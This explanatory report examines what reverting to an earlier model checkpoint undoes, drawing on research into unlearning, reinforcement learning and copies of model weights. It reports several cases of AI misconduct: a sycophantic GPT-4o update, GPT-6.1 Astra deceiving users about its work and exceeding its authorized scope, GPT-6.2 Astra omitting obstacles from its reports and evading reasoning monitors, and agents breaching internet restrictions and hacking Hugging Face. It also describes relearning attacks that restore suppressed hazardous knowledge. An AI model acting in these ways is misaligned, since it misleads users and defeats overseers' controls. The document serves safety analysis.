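# What reverting to an earlier model checkpoint does and does not undo

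## Checkpoints, rollbacks and what an automated research project produces

A large language model is a program built around a very long list of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights a little at a time until the model predicts text, writes code or carries out tasks well. During training, developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints. A rollback replaces a model in use or in training with an earlier checkpoint.

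Engineers have long rolled models back for routine reasons. Rollbacks matter more now because AI companies are handing a growing part of their own research to AI systems, a practice called automated AI research. These systems write code, run experiments and propose methods under varying amounts of human direction. Such a project might produce a model that its developer considers too capable to control, or produce new models faster than anyone can check them. The developer can restore an earlier version, but it is less clear whether that will last, because the project also left behind training methods, datasets, programs and staff who saw the model work. This report calls each of these a carrier, meaning something outside the reverted weights that helps to rebuild the capability. The regain time is the time from the rollback until the lab again has a model with that capability, and it depends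 on which carriers survive.

### What a checkpoint holds

The weights are enough to run a model. To resume training exactly where it stopped, a lab also needs the optimizer's state and the position in the data.

The optimizer is the rule that turns each batch of training text into a change of the weights. A common one, AdamW, keeps two running averages for every single weight. If g_t is the gradient at step t, meaning how steeply the model's error rises or falls as that weight changes, the averages are

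m_t = β₁·m_{t−1} + (1 − β₁)·g_t  and  v_t = β₂·v_{t−1} + (1 − β₂)·g_t²

and the weight then moves by an amount roughly proportional to m_t/√v_t. The averages take up a lot of room. Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022), in *OPT*, an account of how Meta AI trained the 175-billion-weight model OPT-175B, held the weights as 16-bit numbers and the optimizer's state as 32-bit ones. That works out at about 350 gigabytes for the weights and 1.4 terabytes for the two averages.

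A run can do without the optimizer's running averages, even though they take up a lot of space. With β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.95, the values in the OPT run, the averages cover only about the last ten and twenty steps respectively, so new ones form quickly. The K2 Team (2026), at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, showed this at full scale in *K2-Horizon*. They trained a model of 375 billion weights for 210,000 steps, discarded the optimizer state, and continued from the weights alone with a new mix of data. Their only precaution was to raise the learning rate (the size of each adjustment) back up from near zero over 1,000 steps. The weights therefore hold nearly everything that a run has achieved.

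The position in the data is the least familiar item. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) lists what a full record of it contains: how many documents the run has consumed from each source, how many times it has gone through each source, the state of the random number generator that picks the next source, and any text left over in the buffer. The record is small because it only points into the data, which is stored separately, as is the training code.

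Donaghy and colleagues wanted outsiders to be able to audit a training run, so they fixed the order of every arithmetic operation and published a checkpoint every 100 steps. Anyone can replay any step and get exactly the same weights. Deleting a late checkpoint from such a run is therefore reversible, because anyone with an earlier checkpoint, the data and the code can recompute it, though this takes computing time. Their model, OPEN-1B, has only 1.6 billion weights, and ordinary runs don't repeat so exactly, because computers round sums differently depending on the order of addition. Repeating an ordinary run produces slightly different weights, but they are usually close enough to regain a capability.

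### How far back "earlier" lies

A lab builds a model in stages, each starting from the checkpoint the previous stage produced. The first stage, pretraining, uses most of the computing power. The model learns to predict the next token (a word or word fragment) across trillions of tokens of text and code, and the result is called the base model. Post-training follows and takes two main forms. In fine-tuning, developers continue training the model on chosen examples of the behavior they want. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training adjusts the weights to make whatever scored well more likely.

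For the largest K2-Horizon model, pretraining took 450,000 steps and 15.1 trillion tokens. Mid-training, the next stage, added 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully selected material and taught the model to handle long documents. The team then used reinforcement learning to train five separate specialist models, for search, office work, tool use, scientific reasoning and instruction following. They merged the specialists' weights into one model in a few minutes and fine-tuned the result to close the remaining gaps. Post-training took 13.3 days of running time, not counting data preparation and time spent waiting for machines.

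"Going back to an earlier checkpoint" can therefore mean very different things. The K2 Team saved a checkpoint about every 250 steps, so returning to the last one would lose at most 1/1,800 of pretraining. Returning to the point before post-training would lose about two weeks of training, and returning to the previous generation of the model would lose the whole run. Skills for acting as an autonomous agent come mostly from the later stages, so a lab that wants to remove them need not go back far, but it could also restore them quickly. A checkpoint from just before post-training already has some of these skills, because the K2 Team trained the model on records of agents at work from the start of mid-training.

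### Why engineers roll back

Most rollbacks rescue a training run from a fault. The published logbook for OPT-175B, an older model, is still a good record of the practice. Training ran on 992 graphics processors for about two months. Hardware failures forced at least 35 manual restarts, and Zhang and colleagues estimated that they also caused more than 70 automatic ones. In each manual restart, the engineers paused the run, looked for the faulty machines, took them out of service and resumed from the last checkpoint.

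Other interruptions came from the training itself. Now and then the loss, the measure of the model's prediction error, rose sharply instead of falling. The engineers found they could recover by returning to an earlier checkpoint and lowering the learning rate. Certain internal quantities drifted out of their normal range before a breakdown, so the team restarted from checkpoints where those quantities still looked normal. Some remedies failed. For example, the team switched to a simpler optimizer, but progress soon stopped and they switched back.

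Reverting changed only the state of the training run. The data, code, machines and logbook stayed as they were, and the engineers knew what had happened after the old checkpoint the first time. That is why the procedure serves its purpose, which is to get past the same point quickly.

The K2 Team rolled back their largest model 40 times during pretraining, by as many as 4,217 steps. Near step 199,555 of the first phase, the loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18. Software resumed the run from step 199,500, but the jump came back at nearly the same place. Of six attempts that reached step 199,538, five failed there. An engineer then went back to step 196,000, and the run got past the jump. A little later, after more than forty resumptions from one checkpoint, going back slightly further again got the run through. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026) reports an experiment in which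 new jumps occurred even after the researchers reverted the optimizer state and skipped the batches of text on which the loss had jumped. The researchers take this as a sign that the jumps are caused by an underlying instability in the weights and the optimizer state, not by individual batches. A rollback that leaves the cause in place only delays the next jump.

A company may also return its users to an older model because the new one behaves badly or has turned out to be unsafe to offer. This changes which weights are used for the public's requests. The newer weights can stay on the company's disks, and its researchers can go on using them, so the rollback removes the capability only from the product.

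An engineer may type the same command to give up a capability on purpose as to rescue a training run, but the lab now wants to avoid returning to the point it had reached. Everything that makes a rescue quick, including the preserved data, the code and the staff's experience, also makes the capability easier to regain.

### One cycle of automated research

To see how much there is to preserve, it helps to follow one project through. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave nine copies of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 an open problem: how to train a strong model when the only available teacher is a weaker one. They scored each answer by the share of the performance gap recovered,

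(result − weak teacher) / (strong model trained on correct answers − weak teacher),

so that 0 means no improvement on the teacher and 1 means that the poor teaching did no harm. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. It proposed an idea, wrote the code, trained a small model, sent the predictions to an outside scoring service and read off the score. It then posted what it had found to a forum that all nine could read, uploaded its code to a common store, and started again. After five days and about $18,000 the best score stood at 0.97. Two of the human authors had spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23.

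The score somewhat overstates how well the methods work. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the best on a production model, Claude Sonnet 4, it gained half a point, which is within the noise. They kept the forum and the code store outside the sandboxes so that no agent could delete them by accident. Replacing Opus 4.6 with an older model would therefore leave their contents intact, and the methods are simple enough that Wen and colleagues could print each one as a few dozen lines of pseudocode.

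That project produced only methods, but in other systems the result goes straight into the next model. *Sage-Evolve-Preview* (2026) describes a loop in which an agent examines the latest checkpoint's failures, picks one gap, and plans, produces and checks a small addition to the training data. It then trains a new checkpoint and tests it. Helpful additions join a permanent training set. An "experiment memory" records both confirmed findings and failed ideas, so the agent doesn't repeat the failures. Because each round trains on the starting data plus every addition retained so far, a lab that deleted the newest checkpoint would still have the data used to train it.

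*SIA* (Hebbar, Manawat and colleagues, 2026) let an agent choose at each step between retraining the model and rewriting its scaffold, the software that provides the prompts, tools and checks around it. On a test of classifying Chinese criminal cases, scaffold changes raised accuracy by 36.5 percentage points to 50.0 percent, and retraining then added 20.1 points. Reverting the weights would have undone only the gain from retraining.

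Put together, these projects leave behind a long inventory.

| Product | A documented instance | Where it sits |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoints | A new one after each round in *Sage-Evolve-Preview* | Disk |
| Methods | The pseudocode in Wen and colleagues | Disk, and often in print |
| Records of experiments, failures included | The experiment memory in *Sage-Evolve-Preview*; the OPT logbook | Disk |
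| Training data, much of it written by models | About 10 trillion tokens in *K2-Horizon* | Disk |
| Code for training and testing | The agents' code store in Wen and colleagues | Disk |
| Scaffolds | The agent program that SIA rewrites each generation | Disk |
| Practice tasks and the programs that grade them | The reinforcement learning environments in *K2-Horizon* | Disk |
| Transcripts of the model at work, from which another model can learn by imitation (distillation) | The full logs of prompts, answers and tool calls in SIA | Disk |
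| Skill and judgment | The OPT engineers' sense of where to restart | People's heads |
| The knowledge that the thing can be done | The score of 0.97 | People's heads, and everyone's after publication |

A rollback affects the top row. Even there, it takes a model out of use but does not necessarily delete it, and copies may exist in several places. The K2 Team, for example, also uploaded its checkpoints to a commercial storage service.

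### How much of the work AI does now

The size of this inventory depends on how much research AI systems do. The best figures come from the companies that sell these systems.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that the company's model Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code merged into its codebase as of May, up from low single digits before February 2025. In January, a spokesperson had given Fortune (2026) a range of 70 to 90 percent. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though Anthropic concedes that counting lines "is almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". In March, 130 research staff estimated how much more they produced with Claude Mythos Preview, then the company's newest model, than with no AI. Their median answer was about four times, which Anthropic also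 thinks is too high.

Anthropic's strongest evidence concerns work with a fixed goal. The company gives each new model a program that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the program faster. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Mythos Preview averaged about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speedup. Anthropic still sees Claude as far behind its staff at choosing goals.

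OpenAI announced in September 2026 that "according to our measurements" it had an automated research intern. It uses the term for a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It hopes to have a fully fledged automated researcher by March 2028. The company also counts the working days its agents put in. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* rightly treats that count as a measure of how much work OpenAI hands over to the agents. The count doesn't show how many researchers they could replace.

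Even if we discount these figures heavily, they mean that AI systems now write most of the code at one leading lab and run many of the experiments at two, though people still choose the problems. If Anthropic went back to a much older model tomorrow, it would write new code more slowly, but it would still have the code Claude has already written, the experimental results, and the people who asked for that work. Which of these would it have to lose, along with the newer model's weights, for the capability to stay gone?

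## What disappears when the weights are reverted

A lab loses a lot when it gives up the newer weights, even if it keeps everything else. The reverted model lacks whatever training added after the chosen checkpoint, and nobody has to identify those additions first. This makes a rollback more thorough than most attempts to correct a model by training it further.

### What only the later weights hold

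Suppose a lab uses reinforcement learning to make a model good at finding flaws in software, then returns to a checkpoint from before that training. The model in use no longer has the skill. The lab may still have the practice tasks and the programs that grade them, but it would have to repeat the training to get the skill back. Similarly, if a set of documents first appeared in the later training, the earlier checkpoint can't draw on them for facts unless someone puts them in its prompt.

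A rollback also removes dispositions, which are a model's tendencies to act in certain ways across many tasks. Misaligned dispositions, which work against what the developers intend, are hard to deal with by other means. Reinforcement learning can produce one by accident, for instance when it rewards a trick that fools the grading program. Developers can train against a bad habit only once they have noticed it, but an earlier checkpoint lacks every habit that formed later, including those nobody noticed. Good habits are lost too, so if the lab trained the model to refuse dangerous requests during post-training, it will have to repeat that training on a checkpoint from before post-training. A rollback doesn't remove dispositions that formed before the checkpoint, and those that formed afterwards may return through saved data.

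The most distinctive loss is research labor. All nine agents in Wen and colleagues' project ran on the same weights, so restoring an older model would have weakened them all at once, whereas a human team that loses its best member still has the others. The loss can be large. Going back from Mythos Preview to Claude Opus 4 would give up most of the speedup that Anthropic measured in its test with a small training program, and rebuilding would then be slower. The lab loses this labor only if it withdraws the newer model from its own researchers as well as its customers.

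### Reverting compared with unlearning

A rollback discards useful changes along with dangerous ones, so a lab may prefer to keep the newer weights and try to remove only the dangerous changes through machine unlearning. Developers train the model further so that it does badly on examples of what it should lose and well on examples of what it should keep. A common method, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), disrupts the model's internal activity whenever the text concerns the unwanted subject.

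Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, tested whether such methods erase knowledge or only hide it. Their definition of erasure is strict. If Y is the answer to a question, θ the weights and U the unlearning procedure, then U has removed the answer only if

I(U(θ), Y) = 0,

where I is the mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. Had it been 1949, the weights after successful unlearning should look no different.

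Nobody can compute this quantity for a real model, so Deeb and Roger estimated it by retraining. They assembled facts that no one could guess from one another, such as the years of twentieth-century events, and made Llama 3 8B unlearn all of them. They then retrained it on 628 of the facts and tested it on the other 157. Since the retraining didn't cover those 157, a model that answers them correctly must have kept that knowledge through the unlearning. The recovery rate is the unlearned model's accuracy on the 157 after retraining, divided by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining.

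For facts from pretraining, the rate was at least 88 percent with all three methods tested. Even when RMU was applied so strongly that accuracy on the material the model was meant to keep fell to 25 percent, accuracy on the "unlearned" facts was still high after retraining. The retraining material may not need to be related to what was unlearned. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, describes an attack in which fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples restored most of the hazardous capabilities that RMU had suppressed.

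An experiment with invented birthdays shows the difference between hiding knowledge and never having had it. Deeb and Roger trained a model on random names and birth years, then made it hide them, which cut its accuracy to 35 percent. Retraining on some of the birthdays brought accuracy on the others back to 83 percent. A model that had never seen any of the birthdays got no higher than 31.2 percent, not far above the 25 percent expected from guessing on four-choice questions.

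An earlier checkpoint is in the same position as that untaught model. The weights at step t depend only on the starting weights, the data up to step t and some random choices. If a fact first appears after step t, and nothing in the earlier data hints at it, then the weights contain no information about it, I(θ_t, Y) = 0, without any unlearning. No prompt or retraining on other facts can therefore bring it out.

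Reaching the same state by editing the later weights is hard. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, trained one small model on English and Korean and another on English only. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only model until their outputs were nearly identical in both languages. When they fine-tuned each on Korean for 500 steps, the bilingual model regained the language quickly, while the English-only model learned it slowly. A fresh model trained only to imitate the English-only model was about as slow. The bilingual and English-only models had behaved alike before the fine-tuning, so the difference must have come from what earlier training had left in the weights.

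Lee and colleagues suppress the unwanted ability, damage the weights with random noise, and then train the damaged model to imitate the suppressed one. In its strongest form, this method produces a model that resists relearning the ability as well as one trained from scratch on filtered data, and it uses 60 to 80 percent as much computation. Restoring an earlier checkpoint takes almost no computation, but the lab also loses everything else the model has learned since then.

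### More durable unlearning

Newer methods have narrowed the gap. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, looked for the reason why unlearning fails so easily. A model represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers, and most of the variation in those numbers runs along a few dominant directions. Standard unlearning mostly changes the model along these directions, which many texts share, so retraining on almost any similar text pushes the model back. Their approximation for the share of the change that retraining undoes along direction k is

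recovery_k ≈ 1 − exp(−c·σ_k²·T),

where σ_k² is the variance along that direction, T the number of retraining steps and c a constant. Where the variance is large, recovery is almost complete after a few steps. Xiao and colleagues therefore strip out the dominant directions before computing the unlearning signal, so that the changes fall along directions that retraining restores slowly.

They ran Deeb and Roger's test on questions about cyberattacks, where the original model scored 57.6 percent. RMU lowered the score to 28.7 percent, but retraining raised it to 54.6. The new method, combined with two other techniques, gave 25.9 percent before retraining and only 31.6 after, and it lowered the model's score on a test of general knowledge by less than half a point. This is a large improvement, but the formula still predicts slow recovery along the minor directions, and the evaluation focuses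 on relearning and leaves out other ways to extract the knowledge, such as cleverly worded prompts. *Spectral Unlearning* (2026) reports a similar advance with a different update rule. After fine-tuning on a tenth of the removed material, its best variant stayed close to a model that had never trained on any of it. Researchers in this field use the never-trained model as their target, and when the material arrived late in training, the lab already has such a model saved as an earlier checkpoint.

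Lacking knowledge doesn't make a model hard to teach. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) removed the fifth of a training corpus with the most medical content and trained a model of about a billion weights on the rest. After pretraining on some 20 billion tokens, the model needed only 100,000 tokens of medical papers to predict such papers as well as a model trained on the whole corpus. Predicting medical text is much easier than practicing medicine, but the result suggests that a general model can fill a gap quickly when someone has the right data. Glarou and Jaggi also trained a version in which, every 50 steps, they adjusted the weights to make predictions on medical documents worse. That version needed 2.09 million tokens, about twenty times as many but still far fewer than pretraining took.

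Both this method and the one in *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), which confines knowledge of a chosen subject to a removable part of the weights, require the developer to decide before pretraining what it may later want to remove. Neither can be used to remove something the developer did not anticipate.

### Whether the earlier checkpoint already has the capability

The argument that a checkpoint can't leak what it never learned works well for a fact, such as someone's birthday, but less well for a skill, because a model may have learned most of the skill's parts long before it could combine them reliably. An ability that a model has but rarely shows is called latent.

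In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) let a model with 27 billion weights inspect and edit those weights with short programs, and blocked every form of training. In its best session, the model made an edit that raised its accuracy on 490 unseen mathematics problems from 57.2 to 63.8 percent. On one of these problems, the unedited model had repeated a sentence 549 times until it ran out of space, and the edited model answered correctly. At least some of the gain came from removing an obstacle to skills the model already had.

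For rollbacks, the important case is reinforcement learning, since labs use it late in development to produce many of the skills they might want to give up. Researchers disagree about whether it adds abilities or makes existing ones reliable. Much of the evidence uses a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p,

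pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

A model that solves a problem 1 percent of the time looks incapable on a single attempt. Its chance of at least one success is 72 percent with 128 attempts and 92 percent with 256.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models' performance on mathematics, programming and visual problems before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models solved more problems when allowed one attempt at each, but the base models overtook them when allowed many. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion weights was ahead by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts per problem. In a separate training run, the success rate for single attempts at the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 percent, while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts fell.

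Lucky guesses could explain some of this, because a model can reach a correct number by bad reasoning. Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest problems that the base model solved on a test of school mathematics. For 24 of 25 problems, at least one solution was sound. They conclude that the training makes a model more likely to use reasoning it could already produce, and sometimes makes it stop producing rarer solutions that worked. Distillation from a stronger model did extend what their models could solve.

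There is a simple reason why ordinary reinforcement learning should have trouble going further. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, spell it out for a widely used algorithm that samples a group of answers to each problem. Answer i gets a reward r_i of 1 or 0, and training makes it more or less likely according to

A_i = (r_i − mean reward) / (standard deviation + ε),

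where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If every answer fails, every reward is 0 and so is every A_i. The model learns nothing from exactly those problems that lie beyond its reach.

Other researchers report that reinforcement learning can extend a model's abilities. Cai and colleagues cite the ProRL work of Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) for the claim that longer, carefully controlled training extends the range of problems a model can solve. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) studies models as they learn to combine given numbers into a target number. The models also solved larger puzzles, and puzzles whose solutions had a structure absent from the training, which suggests that they had learned to reuse parts of solutions. In *Composition-RL* (2026), a model with 4 billion weights scored 69.4 percent on chains of three linked problems after training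 on pairs, compared with 40.3 percent after reinforcement learning on single problems. That score is an average over eight attempts, so it doesn't show whether the model gained a new ability or became reliable at an old one.

Cai and colleagues made the most direct attempt to settle the matter with pass@k. In each of three rounds, they found problems at the edge of a model's ability, showed it a teacher's worked solutions to about twenty of them, and then applied ordinary reinforcement learning. Across five models and three mathematics tests, this raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 points, while reinforcement learning alone lowered it by 0.5. Results varied widely between models, as in their pass@256 scores on one competition, AIME 2024.

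| Model | Before training (%) | Reinforcement learning alone (%) | With teacher's solutions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 46.7 | 50.0 | 60.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.0 | 26.7 | 52.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 23.3 | 36.7 | 50.0 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct | 53.3 | 36.7 | 60.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 16.7 | 13.3 | 20.0 |

The competition has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points. The last model's scores are also oddly low for one distilled from a strong reasoner. The test may have cut its answers short, in which case some problems counted as unsolvable were solvable. Of 538 cases in which a model had failed a problem 256 times, training with the teacher's help made 226 solvable, but the number of unsolved cases fell only to 350, so about 38 previously solvable cases must have become unsolvable.

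On this evidence, brief reinforcement learning without outside guidance mostly makes existing abilities reliable, and a small amount of guidance is enough to add new ones. The published experiments used fairly small models on problems with short, checkable answers. Yue and colleagues say that larger-scale training and long interaction with an environment might change their result, and leading labs train their agents under both conditions.

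### How far back a lab has to go

If reinforcement learning only made a capability reliable, a checkpoint from just before post-training still has it, with a low success rate. Anyone who can check answers automatically could run that model a few hundred times on each problem and keep the answer that passes. To remove the capability, the lab would have to revert to a checkpoint from before the model learned the underlying skill in pretraining or mid-training, and perhaps to the previous generation. If reinforcement learning created the capability, reverting to the start of post-training removes it, and the lab loses much less training.

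How much a model's rare successes matter depends largely on how easily someone can recognize them. A model that writes a working break-in program once in 256 attempts is already dangerous, because someone can run each program against a test machine to see whether it works. A model that produces one good research plan among 255 bad ones is of little use, because plans can't be checked this way.

Lost reliability matters more on longer tasks. If a task has 20 steps that must all succeed, a model that is 90 percent reliable per step finishes it 12 percent of the time, while one that is 99 percent reliable finishes it 82 percent of the time. Training can therefore turn a model that seldom completes a long project into one that usually does, without adding any new ability. Reverting undoes that improvement unless the lab has a scaffold that checks each step and retries the ones that fail.

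A lab can choose a checkpoint without settling the general dispute. It can give each candidate several hundred attempts at the relevant tasks, then retrain it briefly on some examples and test it on unrelated ones, as Deeb and Roger did, to see whether a hidden ability appears. The latest checkpoint that shows the ability in neither test is a reasonable choice, because one that shows it in either would still have much of what the lab meant to give up.

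### Copies of the later weights

All of this assumes that the later weights are out of reach, and a single surviving copy is enough to undo the rollback. Copies are easy to make and keep. At 16 bits per weight, a model the size of K2-Horizon takes up about 750 gigabytes, which fits on one hard drive. A lab also has a good reason to keep the withdrawn version, since its researchers may want to find out what went wrong. As long as it does, the regain time is the time it takes to load a file. The rollback then lasts only until the lab decides to restore the later weights, and a competitor's next release may pressure it to do so.

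Partners may also hold copies, such as a cloud company that runs the model for its own customers. The lab can change the weights on its own machines, but elsewhere it depends on contracts and on other people's diligence. It loses even that control once the weights are published. For example, no one could recall the OPEN-1B checkpoints from everyone who has downloaded one.

Fine-tuned derivatives are easier to overlook. A customer or another team in the lab may have trained the newer weights a little further for some narrow purpose and renamed the result. It will usually retain most of the original's abilities, but a search for the withdrawn model's files won't find it. Someone could also combine the training of several withdrawn models in a single derivative by merging their weights, as the K2 Team did with its specialists. Some derivatives are harmless on their own because they are only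 small files of changes, useless without the original weights. A derivative that refuses to use the capability, or has supposedly unlearned it, still counts as a copy, because brief retraining may bring the capability back.

Stolen weights are the worst case, partly because the lab may not know about the theft. A thief has no reason to also revert to the earlier checkpoint, so the lab would give up its best model, and any help it offered with defense, while someone else kept using that model.

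## Models withdrawn or reverted in 2025 and 2026, and a rollback imagined in detail

Since 2025, OpenAI has reverted one widely used model, held back another and paused the training of several more. It did so to correct bad behavior or make its own tests safer before carrying on, not to give up a research capability. The cases still show what a lab keeps when it withdraws a model and how soon it has another one. The fullest account of a rollback after automated research has gone wrong is a work of fiction from 2025.

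### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, one of the models behind its chatbot ChatGPT, with an updated version that turned out to be sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives a day-by-day account. Staff watched how people used the new version over the weekend, and by Sunday they could see that it was behaving badly. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives with every conversation, to limit the damage quickly. On Monday, April 28, they began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable.

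To make an update like this, OpenAI post-trains a base model afresh. During reinforcement learning it scores each answer on several counts, such as whether the answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. In simplified form, the model learns to maximize

R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ,

where each r is one of these reward signals and each w is its weight. For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also made changes to do with users' saved memories and newer data. Its early assessment was that each change had looked helpful alone, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. A new term in the sum makes the old ones count for less, and users sometimes prefer an answer because it agrees with them.

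Before launch, the update did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but the company had no sycophancy test in its release process and decided to go ahead.

The rollback removed the bad disposition before anyone had established its cause. Four days after the rollback began, OpenAI still called its explanation preliminary.

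The reversal changed only the version that users were talking to. OpenAI still had the base model, users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the code that turned those ratings into a reward, and it announced no plan to discard any of them. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company promised to keep using feedback but to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. It also began adding sycophancy tests and decided that bad behavior could block a launch even when the metrics looked good. These changes matter more for the future than the restored weights do, because repeating the April training would probably produce a similar model.

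OpenAI could also have used that recipe again fairly soon. It had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in a little under a year, or about one every ten weeks.

### GPT-6.1 Astra and its successor

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due out in October as the successor to its flagship, GPT-6 Astra. The new model was better at finishing difficult tasks without human help, but Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said in a Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint that it had got worse in two ways. It was more deceptive, in that it wasn't always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. It also exceeded its authorized scope by continuing tasks without asking permission, and it sometimes turned to outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

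Jain's statement in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* connects the scope problem with persistence, a trait OpenAI wanted. Developers don't want an agent to give up at the first obstacle, and GPT-6.1 Astra was less "lazy" than earlier models. But an agent that has learned to persist may also keep going when it should stop and ask. If the same training produced both the persistence and the overreach, a rollback would remove both.

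OpenAI did not need to revert anything, because its customers were still using GPT-6 Astra. It gave no sign that it would delete GPT-6.1 Astra. It said only that it would focus on making future models safer, and that it expected them to be even more capable.

On October 26, four weeks after the announcement, OpenAI published *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report on a related model called GPT-6.1 Terra. Its tests include checks for ignoring warnings and deceiving users, faults similar to those that had kept GPT-6.1 Astra from release. GPT-6.2 Astra followed on November 17 and is the subject of Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Neither Bloomberg nor the Journal reports whether OpenAI built it on GPT-6.1 Astra's base model.

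The new model, which OpenAI was selling seven weeks after it held back another as unsafe, is more capable than the one customers already had. Rojas (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*, reports OpenAI's claim that it scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional tasks, at less than a third of the cost. It is also better at AI research than any model OpenAI had sold before. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, which describes GPT-6.2 Astra as the first model OpenAI has released that reaches the "High" level for AI self-improvement in the company's safety rules. OpenAI tested whether the model could diagnose a failed research experiment from its code and logs, cut the time needed to train a small language model, and improve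 an already trained model within a fixed budget.

One of GPT-6.1 Astra's faults seems to have persisted in a milder form in GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI found that the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work, which resembles GPT-6.1 Astra's dishonesty about its own actions. The results don't show how much the new model improved on the shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, because OpenAI compared it with GPT-6 Astra. The tests may also have become less reliable, because GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognizing when it was being tested and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. thezvi therefore suspects that alignment got worse after GPT-6 Astra even though the scores stayed about the same.

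The 50 days between the announcement and the release of GPT-6.2 Astra are a poor measure of how long a lab needs to recover. OpenAI may have started work on the model long before September 28, in which case building it took more than 50 days. But the 50 days also include safety testing and launch preparations, so the model may have been finished well before November 17. OpenAI also had nothing to rebuild. If it kept GPT-6.1 Astra's weights, its regain time was practically zero.

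GPT-6.1 Astra was due out sometime in October, so withholding it made the public wait between 17 and 47 days longer than planned for a new Astra. OpenAI had strong reasons to keep that wait short. It was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, and Bloomberg notes that its main rival, Anthropic, was days away from its initial public offering.

### Pauses without a reversion

That September, OpenAI responded to a different incident by pausing training on its most capable models, which did not include GPT-6.1 Astra. An agent in training had used a gap in the company's internet restrictions to put questions to a public chatbot, and a new monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes. OpenAI cut off the models' internet access before resuming the training. It had only recently resumed when GPT-6.2 Astra came out, so the pause lasted less than two months.

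A lab loses little but time in a pause like this, because training can later continue from the last checkpoint. Meanwhile, its staff can study existing results, write code and plan the next run. OpenAI judged that the fault lay at least partly in the models' surroundings, so it changed those and kept the weights.

OpenAI had responded in a similar way to a more serious incident that summer, when agents it was testing hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI trained it to refuse harmful requests about hacking more reliably and to respect safety restrictions. It also added monitoring that can stop actions the model may not be authorized to take. Such training starts from the existing weights, so the skills that made the agents dangerous may remain in the model, much as the "unlearned" facts did in Deeb and Roger's experiments.

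### The rollback in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a fictional company, OpenBrain, with much stronger reasons to revert to an earlier model. OpenBrain hands its research over to a series of models called Agent-1, Agent-2 and so on. In one of the scenario's two endings, the company races ahead and loses control. In the other, the slowdown ending, it discovers that its best model, Agent-4, is secretly working against it, and returns to older models.

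The scenario describes each model by a multiplier for how much it speeds up algorithmic progress, meaning better methods for building AI rather than more chips. With a multiplier of M, progress that would take time T without AI help takes T/M.

| Model | Multiplier in the story | Time needed for a year's worth of unassisted progress |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-1 in early 2026 | 1.5 | 8 months |
| Agent-2 | 3 | 4 months |
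| Safer-1, built after the rollback | 20 | 18 days |
| Agent-4 | 70 | 5 days |

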